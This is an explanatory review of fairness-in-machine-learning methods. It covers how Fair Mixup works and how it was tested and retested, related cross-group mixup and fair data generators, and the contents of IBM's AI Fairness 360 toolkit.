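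For example, two features might predict the label equally well, so that δ = (1, 1), while the groups differ by 1 on the second feature only. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, gap regularization gives weights of (1, 0.5), halving the second and leaving the first unchanged. If the average of the first feature rises steadily by 1 until the middle of the path and then returns to its starting value, while the average of the second changes at a constant rate, Fair Mixup gives (0.2, 0.5). It cuts the first feature's weight by four-fifths, although the groups don't differ on that feature at all. This may be useful if the rise and return are a sign of overfitting. But if they occur only because the blends don't resemble real people, the cut reduces the use of a helpful and harmless feature without any benefit.

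When every feature changes at a constant rate along the path, D equals ddᵀ and the two solutions are the same, as in the linear case above.

Chuang and Mroueh point out that the projection in Proposition 2 resembles a step in adversarial debiasing, one of the methods they test against. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) introduced this method, which trains a second network to predict the group from the classifier's output and trains the classifier to prevent this. Each update removes the part of the classifier's gradient that lies along the second network's gradient, so that improving accuracy doesn't make the group easier to predict.

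Neither proposition shows that fairness carries over to new data. Both describe the best solution when all the averages are known exactly, but overfitting arises because those averages aren't known exactly. The evidence that Fair Mixup generalises better therefore comes from the experiments.

### Three datasets and three baselines

Chuang and Mroueh compare Fair Mixup with training without a fairness penalty, gap regularization and adversarial debiasing.

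| | Adult | CelebA | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | Income above $50,000 | "Attractive", "smiling" or "wavy hair" | Toxic comment |
| **Groups** | Women and men | Women and men | Comments mentioning Black or Asian identity |
| **Size** | Over 40,000 people | Over 200,000 photographs | 22,835 comments |
| **Model** | Two-layer network, hidden size 200 | ResNet-18 plus two hidden layers | Three-layer network on BERT features |
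| **What they blend** | Inputs | Pixels or internal features | BERT features |
| **Trainings per model** | 10 | No repeats reported | 10 |

ResNet-18 is an 18-layer network for recognising images, and BERT is a language model that here turns each comment into a list of 768 numbers. The Adult data come from the 1994 US census. Chuang and Mroueh blend only inputs on this dataset because they consider the network too shallow to form meaningful internal features.

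The Fair Mixup paper measures accuracy by average precision, which summarises how reliably a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. For each method, it varies λ and plots average precision against the gap on test data. One method beats another if its gap is smaller at the same average precision. The results appear as curves, not tables, so the gains are hard to quantify.

### Results on training and test data

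For demographic parity, Fair Mixup had the best trade-off on all three datasets. Chuang and Mroueh describe the margin on CelebA as large, and blending internal features worked better than blending pixels in all three tasks. The lack of repeated runs matters less on CelebA than it would on a small dataset, but it leaves unclear how much the curves would vary between training runs.

The most direct evidence about generalisation comes from the Adult dataset. Gap regularization did better than Fair Mixup on the training set, as expected of a method that minimises the measured gap, but worse on the test set. This is what we would expect if gap regularization overfits, though the evidence would be more convincing if Chuang and Mroueh had shown the same comparison for the other two datasets.

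The equalized-odds results are weaker. On Adult, Fair Mixup did only slightly better than gap regularization, although its average precision was higher than even the classifier trained with no fairness penalty. When Chuang and Mroueh reduced the hidden size from 200 to 50, Fair Mixup kept its lead on demographic parity, but the two methods performed about equally on equalized odds, and Fair Mixup was ahead only where the gap was small. On Jigsaw, Fair Mixup had the better trade-off for both definitions. Chuang and Mroueh report that both forms of blending generalised well for equalized odds on CelebA, but they don't describe the margin.

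Chuang and Mroueh also plot μ(t) for classifiers trained for demographic parity. They find that flatter paths go with smaller gaps, but this is partly true by construction, since the gap is the difference between the two ends of each curve. The shapes of the curves are more informative. On Jigsaw, the baselines' average toxicity score rose towards the middle of the path and then fell again, which R penalises but ΔDP does not measure. Fair Mixup produced a nearly straight line with a small slope. No real comment corresponds to a blend of two BERT vectors, so a smooth path benefits people only if it also narrows the gap between real comments, as it did here.

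The CelebA paths are harder to reconcile with the theory. In the space of internal features, the curves for the "attractive" task were almost straight for every method, and on a straight path R equals ΔDP. Yet blending internal features gave the smallest gap. Perhaps the paths were less straight earlier in training, or on the training images. The randomness of the blending may also reduce overfitting by itself. Combining gap regularization with ordinary mixup, or with a standard remedy for overfitting such as dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), would have helped separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include such a comparison.

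### Equal averages and unequal decisions

Most of these results measure fairness by average scores, which can match across groups even when decisions differ widely. To catch such cases, Chuang and Mroueh turn the scores into decisions at nine evenly spaced cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9 and average the gaps in selection rates. In their example from the first section, 60% of one group scores 1 and the rest score 0, while everyone in the other group scores 0.6. The whole second group passes at the six cut-offs up to 0.6, giving a gap of 0.4, and none of it passes at the three higher ones, giving a gap of 0.6. The average gap is about 0.47, which they round to 0.5, whereas ΔDP is zero.

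In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proved that ΔDP cannot exceed the selection-rate gap averaged over all cut-offs, so checking that gap is the stricter test. When they trained a network on US employment data with ΔDP as the penalty, the average scores of women and men nearly matched, but the scores were still distributed differently. Fair Mixup can fail in the same way because R depends only on averages. In the example above, μ could stay at 0.6 along the whole path, and the penalty would be zero.

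On Adult, Fair Mixup still had the best trade-off for demographic parity under the stricter measure. For equalized odds, its small lead over gap regularization mostly disappeared, and it did better only where the gap was small. Chuang and Mroueh report this check only for Adult. Their CelebA and Jigsaw results are based on average scores, so the selection rates in those experiments could be less equal than the curves suggest.

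## Have the methods held up, and were they adopted?

Other researchers have tested Fair Mixup with mixed results, and the largest retest did not measure the kind of fairness the method is designed to improve. Later papers on generating fair data mostly compare their methods with generators other than Fairness GAN. IBM's open-source toolkit, AI Fairness 360, includes neither method, although three of Fairness GAN's four authors helped build it.

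### A retest on 80 census tasks

Halevy and colleagues tested Fair Mixup on US census survey data from the ten most populous states in each of four years. For each state and year, they trained classifiers to predict whether a person has a job and whether they earn more than the state's median income. The resulting 80 tasks used about 7.0 million records for employment and 3.5 million for income. Halevy and colleagues used up to 81 overlapping groups, consisting of racial groups, disabled people, and the disabled members of each racial group, whereas Chuang and Mroueh had compared two groups at a time.

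Halevy and colleagues measured fairness by how far a classifier falls short of multicalibration. Suppose it predicts that 50 disabled Black people each have a 60–70% chance of having a job, with an average of 64%, and 27 of them (54%) have one. The gap for that group in that range is 0.10. They calculated this gap for every group in each of ten ranges of predicted probability and took the largest as the classifier's violation.

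Their score is the mean of two relative changes from ordinary training, the percentage rise in balanced accuracy and the percentage fall in this violation. Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on people with the favourable label and its accuracy on people with the unfavourable one. With all groups on the employment task, for example, plain mixup lowered balanced accuracy from 82.37% to 81.64%, a relative loss of 0.9%, and cut the violation from 0.674 to 0.628, or by 6.8%. The mean of those changes is about +3.0, but the published score is +2.89 because the researchers averaged the percentages over 40 datasets. Nearly every method lost a little balanced accuracy, so a positive score reflects a smaller violation.

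The table gives the scores of eight of the 13 training methods.

| Method | Employment, all groups | Employment, disabled people only | Income, all groups | Income, disabled people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced batches alone | −2.69 | +2.08 | −3.04 | −12.29 |
| Plain mixup | +2.89 | −23.20 | +1.22 | +3.20 |
| Balanced mixup, no fairness penalty | −3.31 | +4.50 | −3.10 | −10.80 |
| Fair Mixup, demographic parity | −3.41 | +3.84 | −3.34 | −10.11 |
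| Fair Mixup, equalized odds | −2.26 | +1.73 | −3.55 | −11.12 |
| Fair Mixup, multicalibration penalty | −2.72 | +0.61 | −4.32 | −11.30 |
| Post-processing for multicalibration | +8.31 | −15.28 | +9.87 | −17.82 |
| Plain mixup plus post-processing | +10.36 | −29.27 | +11.64 | −11.37 |

Halevy and colleagues tested ten combinations, five sets of groups for each of two tasks. Fair Mixup did worse than ordinary training in nine of them, whichever of four fairness penalties it used. The exception was the employment task with disabled people as the only group. Post-processing, which sets aside a quarter of the training data to learn corrections for each group, did best when all groups were included but badly with only one group.

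### Balanced batches do most of the damage

Halevy and colleagues separated the effects of Fair Mixup's balanced batches, blending and fairness penalty. In the income test, with disabled people as the only group, balanced batches alone scored −12.29. Adding blends with an ordinary loss gave −10.80, and replacing that loss with the fairness penalty gave −10.11. Balancing therefore accounted for the whole drop in score, and the later steps recovered a little of it.

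Disabled people make up about 7% of the income data but half of each balanced batch. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the classifier then learns less about everyone else, because the batch leaves out many of them.

The same comparison undercuts Fair Mixup's one success, on employment with disabled people only. Balanced mixup without any fairness penalty scored +4.50 there, slightly more than Fair Mixup's +3.84, so the gain may not have come from the penalty. Halevy and colleagues blame both the balancing and the penalty in their introduction, but in their discussion they call the penalty's effect inconclusive, which fits their numbers better.

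Their case for plain mixup over the balanced versions is less clear. Plain mixup trains only on blended examples, while the balanced versions also train on real ones and give the blends less weight. Either difference could explain the results.

### How much the retest proves

Demographic parity and multicalibration can conflict. If 20% of disabled people and 50% of other people have jobs, a well-calibrated classifier will give the two groups average scores of 0.20 and 0.50. The parity version of Fair Mixup penalises this 0.30 difference, so a stronger penalty should make calibration worse. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Halevy and colleagues also built two versions whose penalties compare prediction errors between groups, and these did no better. Halevy and colleagues don't report demographic parity or equalized odds, so their results don't show whether Fair Mixup achieves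 what Chuang and Mroueh designed it for.

Chance probably strongly affects the many-group results. The smallest group in the employment data averages 28.5 people, and the test set contains only some of them. Once they are spread over ten ranges, a range may hold a single person. If that person has a predicted 65% chance of having a job but doesn't have one, the violation is 0.65, however good the classifier is. Ordinary training had a violation of 0.674 with all groups, but only 0.121 with disabled people alone. Differences of two or three points in the many-group scores may therefore be weak evidence of systematic unfairness.

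The researchers also had to extend Fair Mixup to many groups, which they did by averaging the largest group penalties. They chose the settings on California's 2022 data and applied them to every other state and year. Even this search took over a week, and it covered only two penalty weights, 0.25 and 0.5, too few to trace curves like Chuang and Mroueh's. The single-group results are the closest test of the original method, but they too come from one setting each.

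The published figures are also inconsistent. The conference paper by Halevy and colleagues gives only the summary scores, while an appendix to the extended version gives the balanced accuracies and violations behind them. For employment with disabled people only, the violation is 0.121 in the appendix for both ordinary training and plain mixup, which implies a score of about −0.4, not −23.20. Averaging percentages over 40 datasets can cause small discrepancies, but probably not one this large. The two sets of figures disagree noticeably in six of the ten combinations.

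The main result for Fair Mixup's parity version holds, because it falls below ordinary training in the same nine combinations on either set of figures, although the appendix implies a loss of less than one point in five of them. The best-supported failures are on income with disabled people only, where the violation rose from 0.109 to 0.128, and on employment with all groups. The claim that plain mixup performs very badly with a single group on employment should not be given much weight.

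### Cross-group mixup in other hands

A smaller study did measure demographic parity, and Fair Mixup did well on it. Navarro, Little and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentation via Subgroup Mixup for Improving Fairness*, call Fair Mixup the closest work to their own. Their method blends members of an under-represented subgroup, such as women with the favourable label, with their nearest neighbours in another subgroup. Each blend takes the label of whichever example contributes more to it. Because the method only adds these blends to the training data, it needs no penalty and also works for models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient for Fair Mixup to penalise.

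Navarro and colleagues compared Fair Mixup with subgroup mixup on simulated data, using a neural network. When one group was ten times as large as the other, both methods improved demographic parity with little loss of accuracy, and subgroup mixup improved it more. When the favourable label was rare, neither method changed fairness much, but subgroup mixup was more accurate than Fair Mixup. When one subgroup had 10 people and the others had 200 each, Fair Mixup was fairer but lost accuracy. These tests used only five simulated datasets per setting. The study's only test on real data, covering 20,100 law students, used random forests and so left out Fair Mixup.

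Labelling the blends can repeat bias in the original labels. *ProxiMix* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. Suppose a woman and a man have nearly identical jobs, ages and capital gains, but only the man is labelled a high earner. A blend that is 80% the woman will be labelled mostly "low income". ProxiMix also uses the labels of similar people in the other group. Here, two similar men both have high incomes, so two of the three nearby labels are "high" and the blend's label moves towards "high". A setting controls how much the neighbours' labels count.

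Hu and colleagues report that ProxiMix gives fairer predictions than ordinary cross-group mixup, especially when the original labels are heavily biased. They don't compare it with Fair Mixup. Fair Mixup's blends have no labels to correct, but it still learns from the biased labels of the real examples.

Some recent comparisons blend data across groups but don't clearly use Chuang and Mroueh's method. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) includes a baseline that blends both the inputs and the labels of people from different groups, and credits it to the original mixup paper. The baseline's results are therefore evidence about cross-group mixup in general, not about the penalty that distinguishes Fair Mixup.

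Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, name Fair Mixup as a baseline, but they too describe only the blending, not the penalty. They used 112,120 X-rays and 15 possible findings. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with a finding above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the sex with the worse results, the median AUC across findings was 0.760 without correction, 0.628 with blended images and 0.711 with blended internal features.

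Blending images halved the median gap between older and younger patients, from 0.052 to 0.026. But the AUC for the worse-off age group fell from 0.731 to 0.609, so the smaller gap did not help those patients. Some of the loss in AUC may come from too little training, because the blending models trained for 50 passes with batches of 32 images, while the uncorrected model trained for 100 passes with batches of 120.

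### Fair data generators after Fairness GAN

Sattigeri later co-wrote a method that handles equalized odds, a criterion Fairness GAN had left for later work. *Conditionally Independent Data Generation* (Ahuja, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2021) uses a GAN to make one variable independent of another once a third is known. Equalized odds requires the decision to be independent of the group once the true label is known.

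The method generates a decision for each person and also draws one at random. One discriminator learns to distinguish the generated decision from the random one using the person's group and true label. A second learns to do the same without the group. If including the group gives no advantage, the decisions satisfy equalized odds, so the training penalises the squared difference between the two discriminators' losses. Because both discriminators learn from generated decisions, the penalty applies to a reversed bias as much as to the original one, which avoids the weakness in Fairness GAN's fairness term.

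On the Adult census data, Ahuja and colleagues averaged the differences between women's and men's false positive and false negative rates. This gap was 6.0 percentage points without the penalty, and a strong penalty reduced it by 4.6 points while lowering accuracy by 2.0 points from 82.6%. They also tested conditional statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who share a legitimate characteristic, such as years of education. The largest gap at any level of education fell from 38.2 points to about 14.5, and accuracy fell by 3.0 points. In both experiments the network generates only decisions and takes everything else from the real data, so it works more as a fair classifier than as a generator of datasets.

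Four of the six authors worked at IBM Research, and the other two at Mila in Montreal and Purdue University. The title page does not mention the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. The paper discusses FairGAN but does not cite Fairness GAN, with which it shares an author.

FairGAN is also the fairness baseline in *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021). DECAF generates tables of data using a causal graph, a map of which variables influence which. It trains a separate generator for each variable, then cuts selected links, such as the one from gender to income, when it produces the new data. Users can switch to another fairness definition by cutting different links, without retraining. Van Breugel and colleagues count a dataset as fair only if the best classifier trained on it would treat real people fairly, which directly addresses the mismatch between generated data and real people that affects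 Fairness GAN.

Classifiers trained on the original Adult data had a selection-rate gap of 0.180 and an AUC of 0.807. FairGAN's data gave a gap of 0.097 and an AUC of 0.766. DECAF's parity version almost eliminated the gap, at 0.001, but the AUC fell to 0.672. A milder version of DECAF, which allows differences that run through chosen explanatory factors, did better than FairGAN on both measures, with a gap of 0.039 and an AUC of 0.769. An ordinary GAN's data also gave a small gap, 0.089, because they were so poor that the classifier could hardly predict income (an AUC of 0.567).

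DECAF needs a causal graph, which its users must know or estimate from the data. It also does not replace Fairness GAN for photographs. Van Breugel and colleagues say it is difficult to extend DECAF to images, partly because an attribute such as skin colour does not correspond to a single variable in the image.

Work from 2026 suggests that researchers now compare their methods with more recent generators. *FairFinGAN* (2026) compares its financial-data generator with the table generators CTGAN and TabFairGAN. On Dutch census data, the parity version of FairFinGAN cut a neural network's selection-rate gap between the sexes from 0.357 to 0.181, but accuracy dropped from 80.2% to 61.5%. *FairGen* (2026) generates skin images and chest X-rays with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise step by step. Its five baselines don't include Fairness GAN.

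### AI Fairness 360

IBM released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) in 2018 and moved it to the Linux Foundation's AI foundation in 2020. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes the project's two main aims as helping companies use methods from fairness research and giving researchers a common framework for sharing and comparing methods. All 18 authors worked at IBM Research, including Sattigeri, Hoffman and Varshney from the Fairness GAN team.

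The toolkit has four kinds of component: datasets, metrics, explanations of the metrics, and algorithms that reduce bias. Each dataset keeps the features, labels and sensitive attributes together. Every algorithm, including those that change predictions, takes in a dataset and returns a new one. The bank from the first section could load its loan files, mark gender as the sensitive attribute and measure the difference in approval rates. It could then apply a pre-processing algorithm, train a classifier, and measure the difference again in the predictions. It could try another algorithm without changing the other steps.

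At its launch, AIF360 had more than 71 bias metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. One of the algorithms was adversarial debiasing. Another was Kamiran and Calders' reweighting of training examples, a simple method that the Fairness GAN paper left out of its comparisons. The current list of algorithms is longer but includes neither Fairness GAN nor Fair Mixup.

Fairness GAN may be absent from AIF360 because Bellamy and colleagues built the toolkit around tables, though they do not discuss the absence. All seven datasets that came with AIF360 are tables. They note that developers could add a parallel structure for images and other unstructured data, so including Fairness GAN would have required extra work.

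That reason doesn't apply to Fair Mixup, which works on the Adult data, one of the seven datasets. Its later date doesn't rule it out either, because the toolkit now includes SenSeI, which appeared at the same conference in the same year. Outsiders can also contribute. Within days of the launch, a researcher from another group offered his team's algorithm and said that adding it had taken little time. The simplest explanation is that nobody did the work of adding Fair Mixup, but this is an inference.

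SenSeI and the related method SenSR also show that research from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab could reach the toolkit. Their lead author, Mikhail Yurochkin, worked at IBM Research and the lab. Both methods aim for individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly. For example, two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name should get nearly the same score. SenSR trains a classifier to stay accurate under the most damaging changes of this kind, while SenSeI penalises the changes in output that result. Fair Mixup's penalty, by contrast, depends only on averages over many pairs.

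Inclusion in AIF360 makes a method easier to run, but doesn't guarantee that it will work on a new problem. Adversarial debiasing is a common baseline, used by Chuang and Mroueh, Navarro and colleagues, and Ahuja and colleagues. But when Ahuja and colleagues applied it to equalized odds on the Adult data, a moderate penalty widened the gap between women and men by 10.6 percentage points.
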